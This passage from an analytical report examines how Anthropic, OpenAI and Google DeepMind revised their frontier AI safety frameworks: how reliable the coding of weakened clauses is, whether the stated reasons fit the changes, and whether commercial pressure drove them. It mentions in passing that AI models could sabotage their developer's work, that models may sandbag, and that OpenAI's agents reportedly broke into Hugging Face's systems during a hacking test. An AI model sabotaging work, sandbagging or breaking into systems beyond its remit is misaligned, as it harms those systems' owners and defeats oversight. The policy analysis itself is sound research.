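Developers left weakenings and strengthenings out of their accounts about equally often, but when they did mention a change, they were more likely to be vague if it was a weakening. This gives some support to critics who accuse companies of burying bad news, though the evidence is of vagueness, which is a milder charge than omission. On the strict reading, silence was more common among weakenings than among strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven had four strengthenings or fewer, too few for the comparison to be strong evidence.

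### How reliable the coding is

No human coded the texts independently of Zhu. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, Claude models did the checks, and Zhu, who had written the rules, settled the disputed cases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote one of the frameworks under study. The results don't look like favouritism, since both of the Anthropic revisions with published rates show heavy weakening. But Claude models might make the same mistakes about any of these companies, and comparing one Claude model with another would not reveal them.

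To check which judgements were reproducible, two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The scores were 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and both were 0.92 on its direction. They were only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions.

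Nearly all of those disagreements were about whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". This is awkward because the whole difference between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction.

An example from version 3.0 shows why coders can reasonably disagree. Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights in one situation. It announced that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" but did not mention deletion. Zhu first coded this as partially announced, because nobody could have learned from the post that this particular promise was gone. After re-examining it, Zhu changed the code to announced, because the post gave the direction of change for hard unilateral commitments as a group.

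Together, such decisions lowered the lenient rate from 53% in Zhu's earlier coding to 30% after two rounds of re-examination, mostly by moving changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate counts both categories as silent, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. The difference in the strict rate between weakenings and strengthenings shrank but remained after both rounds.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company loosens ten security clauses and writes in its changelog only that it has revised its security requirements. A coder who counts clauses records ten partially announced changes, while one who counts sections records one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Readers who care about a particular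 promise need the finer count, but the coarser one is enough to show the general direction of a revision.

The worked examples that guided the coding may also have made the coders quicker to see loosening. Of the eleven that Zhu lists, ten are weakenings or removals, one is an immaterial change, and none is a strengthening. The high agreement on direction offers limited reassurance, since coders who learned from the same rules could share the same bias.

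Finally, Zhu has no comparable figures for other regulated standards, so nobody can yet tell whether a strict rate of 64% is unusual or whether organisations of all kinds describe their revisions this loosely.

### Did Anthropic drop its promise to define ASL-4?

Coding is hardest when the original commitment was ambiguous. In version 1.0, Anthropic set out the rules for ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to work out ASL-4 before it was needed. But it worded this promise in three ways. It committed in one place to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" and in another to define "ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". A summary table listed both "capabilities and warning sign evaluations" as things to define before training ASL-3 models.

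In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 protections. The same day the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in his newsletter, Obsolete. He reported that the company had released the model without publicly defining ASL-4, which it had promised to do in its 2023 policy. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, and that the current policy did not include these in the detail originally promised.

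Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work but was speaking for himself, called the claim that ASL-4 was undefined "false". He pointed to two thresholds in the policy, CBRN-4 for help with weapons of mass destruction and AI R&D-4 for automated AI research. He wrote that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both and found that it was not an ASL-4 model. The numbering added to the confusion, because AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security and only the threshold above it called for ASL-4.

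Much of the disagreement comes from what "define ASL-4" means.

| What Anthropic had promised to define | Position when Opus 4 came out |
|---|---|
| The capabilities that would call for ASL-4 | Anthropic had published thresholds |
| Evaluations for those capabilities | Anthropic had run tests and described them in a document released with the model, but the policy lacked detailed warning-sign evaluations |
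| The ASL-4 safeguards themselves | Anthropic had left the details to a future update |

Neither side said much about the safeguards, but the 2023 text gives some support to the reading that they are part of a level's definition. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that a level was meant "to primarily refer to a specific set of safety measures". On that definition, a company that has named the dangerous capabilities but not the safeguards has not finished defining the level.

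The deadline was unclear too. Anthropic added the new weapons threshold on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4, and outsiders don't know how far the model's training had gone by then. A commenter on Obsolete's article asked whether the deadline had arrived at all, since Anthropic was applying ASL-3 as a precaution and had not determined that the model needed it.

It is easier to tell whether Anthropic dropped its promise than whether it kept it, because the changelog for version 2.1 records the decision. Anthropic wrote there that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed models at level N, because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It would instead reconsider its thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards. Hubinger and Lovely could therefore both be right, since the thresholds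 could have existed even though the 2023 promise no longer bound the company.

Lovely's word "quietly" is harder to defend. On the web page that lists its revisions, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced, though it did disclose the loss in the changelog at the back of the policy. Lovely later amended the article to say that the page linked to a redline discussing the change. Zhu did not trace this revision, but the preprint's rules include every account the developer publishes, so the change would count as announced.

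A coder could also assign the change to the wrong revision. In version 2.0, five months earlier, Anthropic said it was "currently working on defining" further thresholds that would require ASL-4. Someone comparing that text with version 1.0 might conclude that Anthropic had already dropped the firm deadline, look for an explanation in the October 2024 changelog, and record a silent weakening, even though the explanation came with the next version.

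### Weakening and adaptation

Most outside assessments grade a framework at one point in time and do not track changes to its clauses. SaferAI scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They measure whether a developer has committed to a practice, not how well it follows through, and SaferAI acknowledges that scoring involves judgement.

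Low scores matter for anyone studying revisions because it is hard to tell when a vague commitment has weakened. A company that has promised to act only "as appropriate" can do less next year without changing the text of its policy. SaferAI recommends that developers state how much risk they will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, partly because readers could then see if the figure was later loosened. Every developer scored below 25% on this.

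SaferAI also compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, and found that some commitments had lost strength or detail "without clear justification". Zhu gives worked examples of such losses, based partly on this comparison. Google DeepMind had specified what its monitoring of released models would draw on, but later referred only to "post-market monitoring". It had named three internal councils with a role in governance, but later referred to an "appropriate governance function". Zhu also cites xAI's replacement of its promise of outside testing.

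One of the changes on SaferAI's list, to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research, is more than a loss of detail. The threshold is best known for losing its "e.g. 2x", but the company also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", which may be the larger change. A model used to cross the threshold if it was able to speed up AI development enough, whereas now someone must actually have used it to do so. The rule might stand without "e.g. 2x", since "e.g." introduces an illustration.

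SaferAI is right that a changelog with reasons would have helped outsiders judge such changes, especially xAI's, since xAI left readers to find every change themselves. But a change can be both a legitimate adaptation and a weakening, so SaferAI's contrast between the two is misleading. When Anthropic doubled the interval between its evaluations, it weakened the commitment, but it may also have been adapting sensibly to a schedule that had led to hurried tests. Readers can establish the weakening by comparing the texts, but to judge whether the adaptation was legitimate they would also need to know what the company knew and why it acted.

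The pause commitment shows the same limit. Anthropic's staff may have concluded that a full stop was unnecessary because a stopgap could protect the public equally well, or its executives may have feared having to stop while rivals kept going. A coder would record the clause as weakened and silent in either case, and Zhu does not infer intent from such codes. The coding is more useful for identifying which changes a developer's stated reasons have to explain. Anthropic's reasons for version 2.0, for example, have to explain both the lost pause and the longer interval between tests.

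## Do the stated reasons fit the clauses that changed?

A reason for changing one clause may not be a reason for changing another. For example, Anthropic's experience of hurried tests is a reason to test less often, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from version 2.0 of its policy.

### How the test works

An outsider can test whether the stated reasons fit the revision by listing every reason the developer gave and writing down which clauses each one would lead a drafter to change, and whether the drafter would loosen or tighten them. The outsider then compares these predictions with the actual changes. The most informative results are usually the changes that no stated reason explains and the stated reasons that led to no change.

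The predictions should ideally be written before reading the new text, because a reader who already knows about a change can make almost any reason fit it. In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic said it had made its ASL-3 requirements "more outcome-focused", which meant stating how much protection it had to achieve and leaving the method open. Someone who has seen version 2.0 could argue that this also explains the removal of the pause, since a stopgap that protects the public equally well achieves the same outcome. But a reader who had seen only the stated reason would probably have predicted changes to the list of safeguards and no change to the pause.

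Predicting that a clause will loosen is also too easy. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy into version 3.0, and 56 were weakened, removed or relocated. Predicting one of these outcomes for every commitment would have been right about 81% of the time. The same approach would have been right 73% of the time for OpenAI's 2025 revision and 52% for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. A stated reason therefore deserves credit mainly when we can also use it to identify the clauses that should have stayed the same or become stricter.

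### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI attributed its revision partly to lessons from testing, outside experts and "the field", an explanation too general to predict anything. But it also gave reasons specific enough to check. OpenAI would now track a capability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable".

OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk that people could use a model to manipulate others, from its tracked categories. It said it would handle this risk through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

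The five criteria make this change fairly predictable. Manipulation tends to work gradually, and a society can undo some of the damage, so persuasion might well fail the last criterion, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which one it failed. OpenAI also created "research categories" for risks that could be severe but did not yet meet the criteria, and promised to develop evaluations for them. It included nuclear and radiological risks and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), but not persuasion. The criteria can explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it removed the risk from the framework altogether.

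The replacements, rules for customers and investigations into misuse, mostly take effect once people are using a model, whereas a tracked category commits OpenAI to measuring an ability and having safeguards ready before release. A commercial explanation is possible, since the ability to persuade is hard to separate from the fluency that customers pay for, but nothing in the announcement supports it.

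OpenAI also claimed "stronger requirements" for reducing risk sufficiently. If so, we would expect new or stricter clauses about safeguards, and OpenAI did introduce Safeguards Reports, which describe how it designs protections and checks that they work. Across the whole framework, however, Zhu found only two strengthened commitments and ten new ones, against thirty that OpenAI had weakened, removed or relocated. The claim may well be true of safeguards, but it would be misleading as a description of the whole revision. We can't tell from these counts how much safer or less safe the framework became, because one demanding rule could outweigh several minor losses.

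OpenAI did not mention that it had dropped its firm promise to enable external research and government access. None of its stated reasons would lead us to expect this change. It credited outside experts with some of what it had learned and said it wanted its preparedness work to be more transparent, which are both reasons to keep the promise.

Another unmentioned change appears in a footnote about models that OpenAI has distilled (trained to imitate a larger model), quantised (stored with less numerical precision) or fine-tuned (trained further). Zhu reports that under the new framework, these models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the model they derive from is below the High threshold.

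OpenAI could have justified most of this by its wish to focus on the risks that matter most. A quantised copy is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original, but fine-tuning can give a model abilities that the original lacked. In its announcement, OpenAI says it can now improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and gives this as a reason for more frequent testing. That reasoning would support more care with modified models, while the footnote relaxes the rule for them. The two are in tension, but they don't contradict each other, because the word "ordinarily" allows exceptions.

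### Google DeepMind's "sharpened" thresholds

Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in version 3.0, which suggests that vague thresholds became more specific, yet the threshold for AI research lost its "e.g. 2x". Its baseline also changed from "2020–2024 rates" to "historical rates". That change fits "sharpened" even less well, because the fixed years were part of the rule and not just an example like the 2x, and they gave anyone applying the threshold later a definite pace to measure against. "Historical rates" might come to include years in which AI was already speeding up research, and a model would then need to speed it up further to reach the threshold.

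"Sharpened" was a poor description of removing the number, even if Google DeepMind removed it because nobody could measure a doubling. Five months later, Anthropic put both a number and a baseline in its own threshold, which refers to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". So a developer can at least write such a threshold, whether or not anyone can apply it. "Sharpened" may suit other parts of Google DeepMind's revision, in which Zhu counted seven strengthened commitments and eight new ones.

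### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic gave three main reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. The first was that it had found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

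Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate", although Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that no new realisation about regulation prompted it. Finally, Anthropic argued that the requirements at higher safety levels would be very hard for a company to meet alone. The policy adds that pausing while less careful rivals carried on could make the world less safe.

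The table compares these reasons with the main clauses, using the texts of both versions and Zhu's findings on audits.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Fit with the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if ASL-3 security is not ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Good for the general promise, weaker for this rule |
| Deleting weights | Delete a model's weights if stopgaps cannot secure them | No such promise | Weak |
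| Future security | Protect some future models against theft by states | Recommends this to the whole industry | Partial |
| Security audits | Plan independent checks of security | Moved to a compliance document | None |
| Outside review of whether Anthropic follows its procedures | About once a year | About once a year | Good, since no reason calls for a change |
| AI research threshold | Two levels | Only the higher level | Poor |
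| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered | None |
| Safeguards already in place | ASL-3 | The same or stronger | Good |

The announcement doesn't use the word "pause", but its argument about what one company can do alone is clearly relevant to pausing. That argument concerns the higher safety levels. The specific rules on pausing and deleting weights in version 2.2 applied only to ASL-3, and Anthropic says it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place by itself "at reasonable costs". The stated reason therefore applies to Anthropic's broader promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but doesn't quite apply to these two rules.

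One possible innocent explanation is that the drafters thought the rules for what to do without ASL-3 safeguards were obsolete, since Anthropic had activated those safeguards in May 2025. But the rule on pausing still had some use, because Anthropic also had to establish that its security was sufficient for each more capable model it trained.

The evidence on future security doesn't quite match the clause either. RAND, an American research organisation, has a scale of security levels for model weights that ends at SL5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their comparison for the research organisation GovAI, that the commitment Anthropic turned into a recommendation was mainly about SL4, the level below. RAND's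 judgement is still relevant, because Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that a higher standard might prove necessary, but it doesn't show that SL4 was unachievable.

None of the reasons in the announcement explains why the security audits moved. A company can have its security audited whatever its rivals do, and whether an audit took place is not ambiguous. In the policy's introduction, however, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and deal with further legal requirements in separate documents, which suggests that the audits moved for legal alignment or simplification. Since the audits are still covered elsewhere, the main loss is that readers would not learn from Anthropic's account where they went.

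The change to the AI research threshold is harder to reconcile with the reasons given. The lower of the two old thresholds described a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one described a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic kept the higher one, then remarked that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds. If ambiguity was the problem, one would expect Anthropic to have kept whichever threshold was easier to judge.

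The lower threshold was also the one that Anthropic's models would reach first. Under the old policy, once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer requires this. But Anthropic added a category for models that could sabotage its work, which covers much of the same danger and may apply earlier. For that category, the company promises to report its assessment of the risk. It says it expects to be able to argue that the risk is low, but can't guarantee this.

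Some of the stated reasons support changes that Anthropic barely made. If governments are acting too slowly and no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should try harder to bring about regulation. Williams and Freund make this criticism, and the policy texts partly support it. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had lowered its safeguards because of a reckless rival, it would have had to "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government. The promise in version 3.0 applies more widely but is weaker, since Anthropic says that it will "strive" to advance its recommendations, partly through policy advocacy.

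Williams and Freund also point out, in Anthropic's favour, that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, in which a company rewrites its policy to save money on safeguards it already has to run. It doesn't rule out commercial pressure more generally. Any benefit Anthropic got from the rewrite was more freedom over later models, and a company worried about future delays would have had little reason to change its current safeguards.

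The test can also count against a reason the company did not state. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports the revision alongside the Pentagon's threat that week, in a dispute over military use, to end a contract worth up to $200 million. If that threat had shaped the new policy, we would expect looser clauses about military customers, but version 3.0 does not change Anthropic's limits on military use.

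### Competition as a safety reason and as a commercial one

The test works best when a company hides competition behind another reason, because a clause that only competition explains will then stand out. Anthropic cited competition in the introduction to its new policy, so most clauses it loosened in response to rivals will fit its stated reasons, whether its leaders were thinking about safety or revenue.

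The safety argument is that the total risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. If one careful developer stops to improve its safeguards, the others can carry on, and those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. The developer that stopped will also find it harder to do useful safety research. So stopping alone could leave everyone worse off. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

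This argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, that it needs to be among the leading developers to do its safety research, and that its continued presence does more good than harm. If Anthropic's models push its rivals to move faster, a pause might slow the whole field a little. The policy's introduction does not discuss that possibility.

Jared Kaplan's remarks to *Time*, which NDTV quotes, are closer to the safety argument than one would expect from the headlines. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He was talking about whether a pause would do any good and did not mention revenue or customers, although NDTV described the aim of the change as staying competitive. His remark was also about training, so it gives no reason for dropping the promise to hold back a release.

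Both arguments recommend against a binding promise to pause alone, so the pause clause can't distinguish between them. Other clauses might.

| Clause | If the concern is safety | If the concern is commercial | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay when Anthropic is well ahead | Keep, since no careless rival is about to take over | Drop, or make it rarely apply | Keeps it for "highly capable" models |
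| Delay when all close rivals have strong safeguards | Keep until Anthropic matches them | Drop | Keeps it for "highly capable" models |
| Release to the public | Be stricter than about training, since research can continue internally | Loosen first, since releases bring in revenue | Drops the general promise to hold back either |
| Protection against theft by states | Keep, since thieves may be careless | Loosen if it is expensive | Makes it a recommendation |
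| Minimum spending or staffing for safety | Add, since it need not stop training | Avoid | Sets no minimum |

The two rules on delay favour the safety reading. Someone who cared only about revenue would have no reason to promise a delay when the company was ahead, since the delay would waste its lead. But the promise is narrow. It applies only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which will be rare in a close race. It also covers only "highly capable" models, defined as those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. A model might help someone create a new biological weapon without meeting that definition, and the promise would then not apply even if Anthropic were years ahead. The safety argument does not explain this gap. The promise is therefore only modest evidence about motive, since a commercially minded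 drafter might accept one so unlikely to cost the company money.

Security fits the safety argument less well. If the danger is that careless developers will take the lead, stealing a careful company's model would help them do it, so one would expect protection against theft to be among the last commitments to loosen. Anthropic could fairly answer that a binding requirement it couldn't meet would amount to a pause, but it could still have promised a minimum effort. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that ASL-3 security would probably require 5% to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related work, and version 3.0 contains no such figure. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or investment as a commitment that Anthropic could have made on its own at relatively low cost.

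The two arguments start to overlap in the row on public release. A company can study a dangerous model without selling it, so a concern for safety research seems to justify continued training more than continued release. But sales pay for the research. If Anthropic's leaders believe the company must prosper to make AI safer, they can make a safety argument for almost anything that brings in revenue, and readers can no longer tell from the clauses which reason moved them.

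Anthropic's later conduct shows that it didn't regard every release as essential. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that in November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause fits poorly with a strong version of the argument against holding back alone, but it is compatible with a weaker version, in which Anthropic wanted to choose when to stop rather than promise it in advance.

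A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic could therefore have kept its pause commitment and used the footnote if the situation described in the safety argument arose. Under version 2.2, the requirements were strict by default, and Anthropic could relax them if it found that a rival was behaving dangerously. Version 3.0 starts with weaker requirements, which become stricter only if Anthropic finds that it is well ahead or that its rivals are being careful. Doubtful cases will be common, and in those cases the default has changed from caution to carrying on.

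Williams and Freund also offer a safety reason for this change. A company that relied on the footnote would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot, and they think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company won't follow. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, thought the old policy's text "clearly was communicating itself as an unconditional policy", and recalled conversations with Anthropic employees who had never described the commitments as depending on what other companies did.

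### What a fit or a misfit can prove

A company may leave a change unexplained without meaning to hide it. Several people may have edited the text, and whoever wrote the announcement may not have known about every edit. Zhu compares this with what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. People in one part of a specialised organisation cannot see everything that the other parts have done. A changelog then describes only the changes its writers had in mind.

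If that were the whole explanation, unexplained changes should be about as common among strengthened commitments as among weakened ones. In Zhu's stricter count, there are more of them among the weakened ones. But that doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new measures they helped create.

Asking who would gain from an unexplained change can help identify the reason for it. Anthropic gave no reason for dropping nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these weapons unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it worries about. The company would not obviously profit from the change, so an unstated judgement or an oversight seems more likely than commercial pressure. OpenAI's weaker promise on outside access is more suspicious, because outside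 testing can delay a launch and produce embarrassing results. But OpenAI might have had unstated security concerns about giving outsiders access.

A good fit is weak evidence too, because companies usually write their announcements once they know what the new text will contain, and can choose a respectable justification that matches it. Vague reasons make this even easier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That reason would explain loosening any firm commitment in any policy, so its fit with version 3.0 gives an outsider almost no evidence about why Anthropic changed these clauses.

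A reason is more credible if the company stated it before needing it. Anthropic's policy had included the footnote about reckless rivals since version 2.0, sixteen months before version 3.0, and the first version contained a narrower exception for extreme emergencies. So Anthropic clearly didn't invent the argument about competition to justify the 2026 rewrite. The early date is weaker evidence about motive, because Anthropic could have had commercial reasons for wanting such an exception just as early.

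Anthropic's announcement stressed ambiguity, politics and feasibility, while Kaplan stressed rivals and the board member stressed flexibility. These differences make a coordinated pretext less likely, since a company that had agreed on a cover story would probably have given more consistent explanations. They also make it less likely that one official reason explains why everyone involved supported the change.

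## Would the change have been made without the pressure?

A company's stated reason for changing a clause can fit the clause well and still have made no difference, because the company might have kept the clause if it had faced no commercial pressure. Nobody can rerun the decision without that pressure, but outsiders can ask four questions whose answers depend partly on what drove the change.

| Question | Answer that favours learning | Answer that favours pressure | Weakness |
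|---|---|---|---|
| Was the evidence cited available long before the change? | No, it had just arrived | Yes, and nothing new had come in | Staff may not have studied old evidence until the rule mattered |
| Was the clause about to bind? | No, so keeping it cost little | Yes, a coming model would trigger it | Companies also learn most about a rule when they first apply it |
| Would a narrower amendment have met the stated problem? | No | Yes, but the company went further | A broad rule may be easier to apply |
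| Did the company restore the clause once the pressure passed? | No, it stood by its reasons | Yes | The pressure may never pass |

### Anthropic's change to its rule on insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The company had to withstand attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees, but a footnote limited which employees counted. Anthropic rewrote the footnote on 14 May 2025, six weeks after publishing the previous wording. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

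| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Robust controls against "most insider risk" | Robust controls against "basic insider risk" |
| Who is excluded | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as sophisticated | Not defined | Anyone with lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access |

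Under the old wording, Anthropic had to guard against an employee who worked with the weights and decided to steal them, unless a government had compromised that employee and the threat was highly sophisticated. Anthropic no longer has to guard against any employee with that access under the new wording, even if the theft is crude.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website. In the changelog, it gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. The weapons threshold concerns many people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past those safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. The AI research threshold concerns models that sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't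 require anyone to steal them.

These are arguments about how the dangers work, and Anthropic could have made them on 31 March, when it published the stricter footnote alongside the same two thresholds. It cited no incident, test result or audit from the six weeks before the change, though there may have been some. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the first design for the controls, but doesn't date the audits. Staff building those controls may also have worked out for the first time what it would take to stop every insider. But if so, they looked into it because the coming release required them to apply the rule.

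The clause was certainly about to constrain Anthropic. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic explained that its policy required the ASL-3 standard whenever it had not yet shown that a model was far enough below a threshold, and it had not shown this for Opus 4. It called its use of ASL-3 precautionary because it had not determined that the model needed such protection, but the policy still required it. Anthropic had also anticipated the requirement. After launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if tests had not proved them necessary.

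A clause that is about to apply creates pressure only if it would be hard to meet. Full protection against insiders can slow research considerably, for example if a second person has to inspect all the code and commands that a researcher runs on the weights. Anthropic already had a lighter version, in which employees who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's approval for temporary access. The people who could use this system are the ones the new footnote excludes. Perhaps Anthropic trusted the system to deter them but didn't want to certify that it would stop them.

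Other evidence suggests that the company met the standard only narrowly. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles, just above the minimum it had expected to need. But it had also introduced more than 100 new controls, so it was clearly willing to accept some of the cost of security.

### Was Anthropic out of compliance before the change?

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its standards at the last minute. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. If the phrase covered any system that let people work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, the change might exclude a large share of the technical staff.

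Greenblatt was fairly sympathetic to the reasoning about weapons but not to the reasoning about AI research. A model that could do a junior researcher's work would be valuable to a less careful rival or a hostile government, so its theft could cause harm even if the main danger was sabotage. ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, and later models would be more tempting to steal.

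He also argued that criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that cannot defend against its own staff may not be able to defend against criminals either. Anthropic has a partial answer, since the standard still covers outside criminals and several of its new controls protect employees' devices. But once a hacker controls the account of someone with access to the weights, it is hard for a security system to distinguish the hacker from an insider.

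His most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had broken its own policy before changing it. He asked why Anthropic would change the standard if its controls already met it. He thought that when Anthropic found it could not rule out ASL-3, its controls might have met the new footnote but not the old standard.

Greenblatt himself offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or found a gap in a late security review and then covered it. It might also have decided on ASL-3 after changing the footnote, although it would then have made that decision within about a week of the release. The policy allowed equivalent stopgaps, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and required executives to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A gap in the controls would therefore not have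 been a breach by itself. The change also does not show that there was a gap, because a company can meet a requirement and still remove it as excessive.

One commenter who replied to Greenblatt was not sure that a late change was improper, because a risk that nobody understands well in advance may become clearer as the decisive moment approaches, and an unbiased company might then sensibly choose a lower standard. The commenter conceded that biased judgement would look the same to outsiders, and that this was a good reason to want something stronger than voluntary policies.

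Greenblatt answered that companies publish safety policies partly so that outsiders can comment on them and press for better ones, which outsiders can't do if the text changes just before it applies. He said people should count such a change as somewhat bad by default, especially without a satisfactory explanation, though he did not claim that a reasonable company would never make one. Anthropic had explained the change but not its timing. The commenter largely accepted Greenblatt's answer and suggested that companies allow a period for public comment before a revision takes effect.

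Greenblatt's procedural complaint is separate from a complaint about Anthropic's motives. It holds even if Anthropic acted entirely on what it had learned, because a late change still deprives outsiders of the chance to object.

### Could Anthropic have changed less, and did it change back?

Anthropic said the problem was that its standard guarded against people who added little to the risk. It could have solved most of that problem with a smaller edit.

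Anthropic could have limited the exclusion to models that had reached only the weapons threshold. Opus 4 did not need the exclusion to cover models at the AI research threshold, since as late as February 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it. Anthropic could also have excluded only employees with lasting access, or capped the number excluded. Its argument depends on the group being small, and elsewhere in the same standard it estimated the size of another excluded group, at about ten non-state attackers with the resources of a state. It gave no figure for employees, so the exclusion grows automatically as more staff become eligible to request access.

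There are ordinary reasons to prefer the broader edit. A single standard for every ASL-3 model is simpler to run than two, and a cap would need constant checking. Still, the stated reasons explain the weapons half of the change better than the rest, which a second factor could have influenced.

Anthropic never restored the old footnote. By version 3.4, in July 2026, it no longer set out its future safeguards as lists of attackers and controls. For models that could help amateurs make known kinds of weapon, it recommended that the whole industry guard against "opportunistic theft" of weights, and did not mention insiders. Protection against malicious insiders appeared only at a much higher threshold, for AI systems that could replace a top research team. At that level Anthropic recommended restricting even a company's chief executive, and it promised to monitor its own AI development for worrying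 behaviour by insiders.

Fourteen months after the deadline, Anthropic still held the view it had given in May 2025, that insiders matter little to the risk from amateurs with weapons. This is modest evidence that the view was sincere, since a company that had invented a reason to get past one release would have had less need to keep it. It doesn't rule out pressure, because Anthropic has kept releasing models and the old footnote would have been a burden each time.

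The release very probably explains why Anthropic changed the footnote in May rather than later. Anthropic may have honestly believed that the old rule was too strict, at least for weapons. It is much more doubtful that it would have loosened the rule as much without a release eight days away.

### OpenAI's stricter rules after July 2026

The same questions apply to a revision that made a company's work slower and more expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The next month, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. It said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, and that its stricter safeguards were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,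 Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

No new framework was known by early December, but OpenAI had described its new rules in other publications. The table draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

| Date | Publication | What changed |
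|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Update on safeguards | Isolates risky work from other systems; aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity; requires extra monitoring of advanced models that can use external tools |
| 29 October | Model Spec | Reorganises the rules for how models should behave around five values; sets no new conditions for training or release |
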